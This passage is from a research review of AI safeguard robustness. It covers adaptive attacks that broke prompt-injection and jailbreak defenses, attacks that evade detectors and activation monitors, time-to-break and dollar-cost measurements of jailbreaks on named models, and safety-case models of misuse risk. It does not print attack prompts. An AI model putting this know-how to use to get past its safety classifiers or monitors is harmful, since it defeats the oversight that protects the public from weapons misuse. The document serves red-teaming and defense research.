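Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for eight defenses against prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, seven months before Nasr and colleagues. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their attacks were versions of GCG and a related algorithm, adapted to each defense.

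With no defense, plain injections hijacked the Vicuna agent 56% of the time and the Llama agent 9% of the time. Most of the defenses lowered these figures, and extra training on attack examples brought Vicuna's down to 12%. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents. (They tried only six of the defenses on the Llama agent, whose format already separates tool output from the rest of the conversation.)

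Each adapted attack added defeating the defense to its optimization goal. To beat a detector, for example, the algorithm searched for a string that would make the agent obey and the detector classify the text as harmless. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the plain injections, but 1% of the adapted ones aimed at Vicuna and 10% of those aimed at Llama.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, such as the strings that generic GCG produces. The filter caught 65% of the generic strings, and attacks using them succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent. When the attackers optimized strings to look plausible, the filter caught 1% of them and the attacks succeeded 76% of the time. On the Llama agent, the success rates were 22% for generic strings and 61% for plausible-looking ones. Testing only with generic GCG would have made the filter look quite good.

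The study assumed that the attacker had the agent's weights, the detector's weights and the full prompts, which is realistic for openly published models but generous to the attacker for others. It did not measure how much each defense interfered with normal use. Both models were weak even when the study came out, so the study is better evidence about testing methods than about the agents that companies run now.

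### Defenses that look inside the model

An attacker can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but some researchers hope that all of them look alike inside the model. Their defenses examine or change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns input into a response. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains a model to divert its own processing when harmful content begins to form. It reported that even an attack that optimizes the input embeddings directly, without having to find real words, succeeded only 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B.

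Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these numbers because attacks with that much freedom normally succeed every time. They replaced the optimizer and started from meaningful text instead of a row of identical letters, and success rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. When they also generated 20 responses to each harmful request during the attack, instead of judging a single one, success reached 100% on both. The last step gives the attacker more tries, so the 100% isn't directly comparable with the original figures, but the first two changes added no tries and still raised success by more than 40 points.

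Schwinn and Geisler say that an attack on embeddings is unrealistically strong for testing a proprietary model, whose users can submit only text. Such an attack matters mainly for models that anyone can download. This limit is much less reassuring now that Nasr and colleagues have reached a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers using ordinary text.

Other defenses leave the model unchanged and add a monitor that reads its activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports attacks on several types of monitor, including small classifiers trained on activations and detectors that flag unusual activations. The attacks found inputs that produced the harmful behavior while the activations looked harmless to the monitor. Such activations seem to be widespread, which makes it harder to train the monitor to recognize them from collected examples.

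Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, cite both of these results and examine a further defense of this kind. JBShield computes two scores from a model's activations, one for how toxic a prompt seems and one for how much it resembles a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Its creators had reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B even for an attack that they had modified to target the scores. Derya and Sunar found neither a detailed description of that attack nor its code, so they built their own in three stages:

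- The first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse. It got past JBShield at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector noticed nearly everything.
- The second attacked only the detector. Lowering the jailbreak score alone never produced a harmful answer, but lowering the toxicity score alone succeeded 50% of the time. An attacker has to lower only one of the two scores, since JBShield requires both.
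- The third weakened refusal and lowered the toxicity score together. Its success rate averaged 46.2% over five settings and reached 53.4% in the best one.

JBShield can also adjust the model's activations when it detects a jailbreak, but with this turned on, the third attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated the defense with different numbers of examples, the highest success rates were 64.1% against the detector and 38.0% against the adjustment.

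These percentages exclude prompts for which the attack produced no candidate. The third attack produced candidates for 88 of 100 prompts and succeeded on 53.4% of those, or 47. The toxicity-only attack produced candidates for 94 and succeeded on half of them, also 47. The third attack therefore succeeded on no more prompts than the simpler one before it. Both attacks are evidence against JBShield, since each got through on nearly half of the prompts, where the reported figure was zero.

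Derya and Sunar then propose a replacement that compares activations at three depths in the network and at the last five word fragments of the prompt, and flags unusual combinations. It caught all 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield. They also attacked the replacement with full knowledge of its design, as Nasr and colleagues ask of people who propose defenses. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps.

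Given this record, that 7% deserves limited weight. The defense's own builders measured it on one model, with a cap of 600 steps per prompt, and most of the attacks ran close to the cap. Derya and Sunar also report a weakness that is easier to exploit. Their detector catches only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an existing attack in which one language model rewrites a request in fluent prose until another complies, while JBShield catches 77%. The model might still refuse some of the prompts that the detector misses, but an attacker would surely try PAIR before a compute-intensive optimization.

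### Are these defenses getting harder to test?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue in *Position* (2025) that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image models. They warn that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image stays within a set limit, ε. Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak, because someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Instructions for a bomb may be detailed, confident and useless, and a judge without expertise often can't tell. Text attacks also have no limit like ε, since an attacker may type anything at any length. That makes it hard to know whether the worst input has been found, and hard to compare two defenses, because different attackers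 will have tried different things.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, which makes attacks look more effective than they are. Judging errors can also favor the defense. If a defense filters replies with a model much like the judge, it removes the replies the judge would have marked as harmful. It can then score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful replies that both models miss.

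Nasr and colleagues had a related problem with their automated attacker. While attacking StruQ, it learned that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, even though this showed nothing useful about the defense. They therefore checked all their reported successes by hand.

The problem is much smaller for prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues defend their own measurements by noting that the agent either sent the attacker's email or did not. Of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, they tested eight on AgentDojo, which checks mostly automatically whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of an injection is often clear, but say the difficulty lies in building realistic test environments and finding strong attacks. Outsiders also have trouble testing commercial models because developers update them without notice, so nobody can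 repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks than older ones, but say that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. Their argument supports doubt about claims of progress, but it doesn't show that there has been none. If nobody can measure robustness well, nobody can show that it has stayed the same either. Either way, a defense that withstood an attack on text may have faced a poor attack, and even a careful tester may be unable to tell.

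### What defenders can say in reply

Most of the 12 defenses came from research papers, so a company can fairly say that its own product isn't among them. Model Armor is an exception, and the search attack beat it in 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% with GPT-5 Mini. But only two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly defend against jailbreaks. Those two provide limited evidence about the safeguards of a large public chatbot, which may combine several defenses and have staff who can respond to attacks.

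Nasr and colleagues also evaluated each defense in isolation, and Zhan and colleagues list the lack of combinations among the limits of their study. An attacker who has to get past two defenses at once may find it much harder. Nasr and colleagues do offer a little evidence on this, because they also ran the external defenses on MetaSecAlign, in effect testing two defenses together. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone, 99% with spotlighting added, 84% with MELON, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. Some combinations helped, but none came close to stopping the attack, and the PIGuard pair completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, down from 73%. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem, but they still think detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. These figures are little evidence of how attacks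 would fare against full systems with many layers.

The search that Nasr and colleagues ran was allowed at most 800 queries per scenario, compared with 256,000 for a standard GCG run. Among the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all models and defenses. These figures weaken another complaint about the paper, that it assumes an adversary with a large amount of computing power, which few real attackers have.

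The attackers had more generous access to feedback than to computing power. The search used each detector's verdict and confidence score along with the agent's output, and the contestants could see the agent's reasoning. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's inbox sees none of this and may get only one chance. She can get the same feedback by building her own copy of the system if the developer has published the detector and she can guess the rest. If the detector is private and she doesn't know the prompt, the published success rates probably overstate how often she would succeed in her first few tries.

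These objections do not vindicate the original claims, because the papers that proposed the defenses reported near-zero attack success rates and modest adapted attacks achieved much higher ones. The objections do have force on how much protection remains in practice, which Nasr and colleagues deliberately left aside. They write that their aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense" but to find out whether it is effective. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not offer real computational security.

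A company choosing between defenses might still want to know how much each one slows an attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median search needed 13 queries to find its first working injection with no defense, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Both defenses are broken by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, but PIGuard slowed the search much more and stopped it entirely in 29% of scenarios. The medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate PIGuard's effect. But PIGuard also prevented almost half of the agent's ordinary work. To decide whether that trade is worthwhile, the company would need to know how much time and money the extra queries take.

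## The case for measurement: hours, bounties and dollars needed to break a safeguard

People who want to measure attacker effort mostly expect that a skilled attacker will adapt to and get past any safeguard now in use, so they ask how long it takes and what it costs. Insurers treat safes this way. A safe with the American rating TL-30 is one that professional testers with good tools failed to open in 30 minutes of working time. A jeweler who knows the police arrive within ten minutes can use that number, even though the safe would open eventually.

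This approach is useful only if safeguards differ a lot in how much effort it takes to break them, and if testers can measure the difference. There is strong evidence that they differ, but the measurements are still crude and easy to misread.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

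A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every system the same grade, even though the attacks took very different amounts of time. The ten minutes and seven hours that Davies described in his talk come from this work and are the basis for the institute's claim of a fortyfold increase. They are the times an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal attack that made the model comply with a high share of requests for help with biological misuse.

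The fortyfold figure compares only two systems, too few to establish a trend. The institute doesn't name them, and they may come from different companies, in which case some of the gap could have existed all along.

The two times also cover different work, since the seven hours include inventing a new attack, while the ten minutes exclude the time spent inventing the public one. The increase still matters to an attacker, who could copy a method from the internet for the first system but had to do original work for the second. Davies calls time-to-break a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

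Systems from about the same date differ nearly as much. Davies's team jailbroke one recent model in about five hours for biological misuse and in about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about five hours and others about 30 minutes. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were quick to jailbreak because an attacker can remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifier.

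Davies thinks this explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions. A company can truthfully report that its new model strongly resists requests about biological weapons, while people on social media post toxic output from it soon after launch.

### Why some safeguards take longer to break

The institute found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks, although some people expected when Davies began this work that smarter models would recognize attacks and refuse. It compared each model's score on a standard capability test with its resistance to a set of attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, a company that organizes red-teaming competitions. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

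The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. A more capable model can even help the attacker. If the model can process an unusual language or encoding that the weaker classifier monitoring it can't, the attacker and the model can exchange harmful messages without the classifier detecting them.

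The low correlation rules out capability as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that investment is the cause, since nobody plotted resistance against spending. The best evidence for investment is the gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model, because capability is held constant and biological misuse is where companies have added the most protection. Part of that gap may instead reflect the subject matter. The institute notes that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because a company can block more without annoying its customers.

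### Anthropic's bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic ran two tests of a new safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, with apparently opposite results. Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a bug bounty on a prototype. Over about two months in 2024, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

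From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online and invited the public to try to make it answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. By its own count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The bounty and the demonstration gave similar results in terms of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of the bounty, and one in about 3,700 hours of the demonstration. Someone who had read about only one of them could have concluded either that the classifiers were close to unbreakable or that the public broke them in a week.

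The participant counts are also consistent. If each bounty participant had the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak as the average person in the demonstration, 1 in 339, then 183 participants would have found none 58% of the time. The bounty's failure to find one was therefore about what one should expect from a system that the public could break.

This comparison is rough. The two groups had different skills, questions and prizes. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had built a less restrictive version by the time of the demonstration, so the two groups may not have attacked the same defense. Still, the comparison illustrates the value of measuring effort, because the estimate barely changed even though the verdict went from "held" to "broken".

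The 3,700 hours are the combined time of a crowd whose members mostly worked separately and probably repeated each other's failures. The average participant spent about 11 hours. A criminal with the right idea would not have to spend time on everyone else's wrong ones, so the total overstates the time the best attacker would need. It also isn't comparable to the seven hours that UK AISI reports, which are the time of skilled specialists.

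In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers describe a successor to the company's earlier classifiers that uses less compute. They thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, for attacking various versions.

### How FAR.AI put a price on jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and measured in dollars the effort needed to break their safeguards (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

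The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Some can disguise a harmful request on their own, while others strengthen the disguise, change the format of the text or add a follow-up message. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers tested 1,500 combinations on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

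The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running everything against everything would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered the attacks separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried every attack on 8 requests from the domain and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
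3. They ran the rest on all 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them, or 54.

An attack needed to pass in only one domain, so a jailbreak that works on explosives and nothing else counts as universal here.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of one, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
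| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; calculated floor of about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; calculated floor of about $14,200 |

A language model judged whether each attack had worked. The researchers checked 600 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The judge's errors probably don't explain the zeros, because people who read 200 randomly chosen attempts on slightly older Claude and GPT models found no successes.

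The results agree with UK AISI's that companies have concentrated their protection on biology. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but even the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

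Timm and colleagues also found that the strongest safeguards had been developed for more than a year. Some caution is needed because FAR.AI had helped test Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have fixed the kinds of weaknesses that FAR.AI's researchers tend to look for.

### What $58 and $14,200 mean

The $58 is the average cost per jailbreak. FAR.AI divided its spending on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. In Schechter's terms, the $58 is an upper bound on the cost of breaking the system, since anyone with the same tools could expect to do it for about that much. Further testing can only lower that bound unless SpaceXAI changes the safeguard.

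The ceiling covers the fees for querying the model and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An outsider would have to build something like it, and *AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't estimate what that would cost.

The estimated price also depends on how it is calculated. Timm and colleagues separately estimated an attacker's expected cost for one confirmed jailbreak in a chosen domain. If the attacker first screens candidates cheaply, the estimates outside biology run from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without screening, the estimates for Gemini rise to between $1,900 and $6,200. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the ranking is more reliable than any one price.

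FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 from a statistical rule, rather than reporting what it spent before giving up. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in *n*. None of 1,000 random attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5, so probably fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations are. An attacker drawing combinations at random would expect to try more than 330 before finding a universal one, and FAR.AI converted that number into dollars.

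The same $14,200 figure appears in all 12 pairings of model and domain where random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure reflects the size of the search, so it can't show that one of these safeguards is stronger than another.

We also learn little from it about attackers who search in some other way. The calculation supports this figure as a minimum only for people drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool, though Timm and colleagues write at one point that anyone looking for a universal jailbreak would have to spend at least that much. Their own results varied greatly with the method. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the expert's rate was about 26 times the random one. The expert's 500 attacks also failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is further evidence in those models' favor, though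 it comes from one person using the same building blocks.

All 1,500 attacks were also fixed in advance, so this was a static evaluation, though a much broader one than usual. FAR.AI left out methods that query the model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that came out clean. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest one possible.

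FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, handles this asymmetry well. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that other companies already provide, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that one that passes may still be insecure.

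### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the findings "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively and protects them in several layers.

He has a point about severity. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or whether they would help someone who already has a search engine. Outside experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were, since similar questions come up in ordinary industrial work.

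The industry is moving toward grading severity as well. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four qualities, including how easy it is to discover. The capability an attacker gains matters most and limits the other scores, so a jailbreak that is easy to find still rates low if it gives the attacker nothing new. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

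But the leaderboard's incompleteness doesn't help Gemini much. A broader test would have added attacks, which couldn't reduce the number of universal jailbreaks below the 249 that FAR.AI found. Google could rebut this result by showing that most of these jailbreaks yield wrong or useless answers, but Shah's statement doesn't claim that. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers less as models become more capable.

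### Rankings depend on the attack

FAR.AI showed that its ranking holds under different accounting, but it didn't test whether other kinds of attack would give the same ranking, and Cisco's tests suggest that they often don't. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could react to refusals.

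The models ranked differently on the two tests. About 18% of single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. By contrast, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all, about 8%, in the longer conversations. The longer attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on.

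A buyer who had looked only at single prompts would have picked Claude over Nova, while a buyer worried about patient attackers might have picked Nova. Neither test is wrong, but a measurement of effort is only as good as the attackers involved. Large gaps between models are probably real, but two models that score close together on one leaderboard could easily change places on the next.

Rankings also differ by type of risk. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures prompt injection, among other things. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's result doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's $278 break, because FAR.AI broke an older model and used jailbreaks rather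 than prompt injections.

### Fifteen minutes on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Two months before the leaderboard, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in a much simpler way. In Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, three researchers report that the model refused every harmful request they put to it directly. They then tried three attacks, none of which needed expertise in machine learning:

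- The first was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes to apply, needed no changes, and succeeded every time.
- The second took about 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time.
- The third took about 150 minutes and also succeeded 99.6% of the time.

The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

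These few attacks establish more about DeepSeek-V4-Pro than 1,500 attacks do about Claude Fable 5. One success in 15 minutes sets an upper limit on the effort needed, and no later test can raise that limit for copies people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks on DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add a filter.

The test also shows that a model's response to direct requests reveals little about how well its safeguards resist attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard has a similar example. When Timm and colleagues sent the 360 harmful requests without any jailbreak, ten times each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied with only one, Grok 4.5 with 15 and Claude Fable 5 with none. Gemini's safeguards looked as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's in these results, and the difference appeared only in the attacks.

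An attacker who meets a refusal from one model can take the same request to another. FAR.AI's own researchers did something similar when they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard. If DeepSeek's model can do a task well enough, stronger safeguards on Anthropic's models don't raise the attacker's costs. Making Claude Fable 5 expensive to break therefore limits access only to abilities that less guarded models lack.

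UK AISI accepts this and still thinks the effort is worth demanding. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so that companies and governments can't keep every such model guarded. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems give governments time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get. The time gained from a safeguard that takes seven hours to jailbreak depends on who is attacking and how much the model would help them, which the institute tries to estimate in its safety case.

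## The case for measurement: red-team effort inside a safety case

Hours of red-team work measure effort, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which UK AISI helped to write for a hypothetical company, shows how a developer could use those hours to estimate harm. Without safeguards, the company's assistant would give real help toward some large-scale harm, such as making a dangerous pathogen. The company has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, which it might state in deaths or dollars per year.

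For the safety case, the company names the attackers it is worried about and has a red team measure how much effort they would need to get past the defenses. It then estimates how many attackers would put in that much effort and uses that number to estimate the expected harm. After release, it keeps checking whether the required effort has fallen.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use an AI assistant for a serious crime. Without safeguards, 2% of them, or 20 people, would succeed. None could succeed without the assistant. Each success does $10 million of damage, and the company will tolerate at most $50 million a year, or five successes.

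The company adds a safeguard, and its red team finds that getting past it takes weeks of work. Experts judge that 90% of the would-be misusers would give up. The other 100 would carry on and 2 of them would succeed. The expected damage is $20 million, so the company releases the assistant.

Then someone finds a working jailbreak and posts it on a forum. The 900 people who would have given up now only have to copy it, and the estimate goes back to 20 successes. The red team measured the required effort correctly, but attackers no longer need that much.

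| Scenario (all figures invented) | People who persist | Successes a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 20 | $200 million |
| Safeguard makes 90% give up | 100 | 2 | $20 million |
| Safeguard makes 75% give up | 250 | 5 | $50 million |
| 90% give up, but those who persist are three times as likely to succeed | 100 | 6 | $60 million |
| A shared jailbreak works all year | 1,000 | 20 | $200 million |

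The fourth row matters because people who persist through weeks of refusals are probably more determined and more skilled than average, so a safeguard that stops 90% of people may stop much less than 90% of the harm.

The damage from a shared jailbreak also depends on how long it works. If the company fixes it after one month, the year's total is about 3.5 successes, still under the limit. The total reaches the limit if jailbreaks circulate for two months of the year.

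### Naming the attackers

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps in which developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and plan together are good enough. For the first step, the institute suggests rewriting a usage policy as a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so, preferably one that specifies the attackers.

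Clymer and colleagues define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an effort as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

This makes the red team's job manageable, because testers can plausibly match a novice's skills and budget. It also excludes expert groups and governments. The company justifies the exclusion with tests of the unguarded model's capabilities and experts' interpretation of the results. If the experts are wrong and the assistant also helps skilled groups, the company could underestimate the harm even if it does everything else correctly.

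### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm, and the company keeps the set from the people who build the safeguards. Each red-teamer then tries to get as many requests answered as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). These scores give a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests answered against time spent.

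This link has the best evidence, since UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI have all measured the effort it takes to break real safeguards. Clymer and colleagues add conditions meant to ensure that the red team finds evasion easier than a novice would:

- The company hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and gives them no shares in the company.
- It drops contractors who do much worse than the others, so that boredom doesn't pass for robustness.
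- Red-teamers can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets, and can start with the easiest requests.

Relying on a team like this also means assuming that it does better than the people who will attack the product. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports some progress on this. The company aimed to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged its own result, and matching bounty participants is easier than matching every future attacker.

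Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the company tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Testers can't legally try every method a criminal might use, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much easier those methods would make getting an account.

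### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate expected harm with what they call an uplift model:

expected harm per year = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the chance of success averaged over people with different amounts of patience. The company computes the formula for a world with its assistant and for a world without it, and the difference is the uplift. (In the published version, the formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which looks like a misprint.)

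The safeguard enters the model by slowing people down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who faces no safeguards completes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests, and the company takes it from the red team's curves. Under the equation, a novice who faces safeguards has the same chance of success as one who made the same requests without them, but takes longer to reach it.

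Suppose a novice can use three answers a day and needs 60, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds two days for every three answers, so the project now takes 60 days. Someone willing to spend only 30 days would get 30 answers, and would have the same chance of success as a novice facing no safeguards would have after 10 days.

A universal jailbreak changes this calculation, because nearly all the evasion time comes before the first answer. If the seven hours that UK AISI's expert needed went into the formula unchanged, they would delay a novice's project by about one working day. The uplift model counts only projects that last more than two weeks, and few people would abandon one over a day's delay.

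The safeguard would then deter people only if novices are much slower than experts, or if bans and patching add a lot of time. The hypothetical company retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. If each jailbreak stopped working after a day and the next one took seven hours to find, a novice would spend about a working day on evasion for every day's worth of answers, and the project would take roughly twice as long. This estimate assumes that the patches work and that the tenth jailbreak is as hard to find as the first.

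To make the test fair, Clymer and colleagues have the company patch after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Otherwise a red-teamer with one universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, which would not benefit a novice.

The company has no comparable measurements for the other numbers in the formula. Threat experts estimate how many people attempt the harm, how long they persist, and how much damage each success does. They also estimate the success curves, with help from tests of the model's capabilities.

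The model also simplifies by assuming that the number of attempts each year is fixed, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that novices facing safeguards send the same requests in the same order as they would without them. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The independence assumption fails when attackers share a jailbreak, because one person's discovery then raises everyone's chances.

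If a safety case subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, an assistant could pass because other companies' safeguards are bad. When a competitor's poorly guarded model already gives the same help, that baseline risk is higher and the uplift from the company's own assistant is smaller. The calculation correctly measures what one release adds, but if every company relied on it, each could justify its release by pointing to the others' models while the total risk stayed high.

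### Watching for a fall in the cost

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, and those who find one may share it without intending harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working while the assistant is available, and let it search the internet for new methods. The company also pays for reported jailbreaks, much as Schechter proposed, and buys them on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

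To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. In the invented example above, successes jump from 2 to 20 at once, but people who start using the jailbreak today for real projects would finish weeks or months later.

The three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news. The company also has to know that the jailbreak exists, and the red team can't find it on the internet if a group keeps it private. However, the case only needs to cover novices, who are less likely to have a private jailbreak.

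The argument works best for slow projects that need many answers. Clymer and colleagues say it is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen faster than a company can respond. That gap became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker who jailbroke such a model might need only hours, so a one-month deadline would be of little use.

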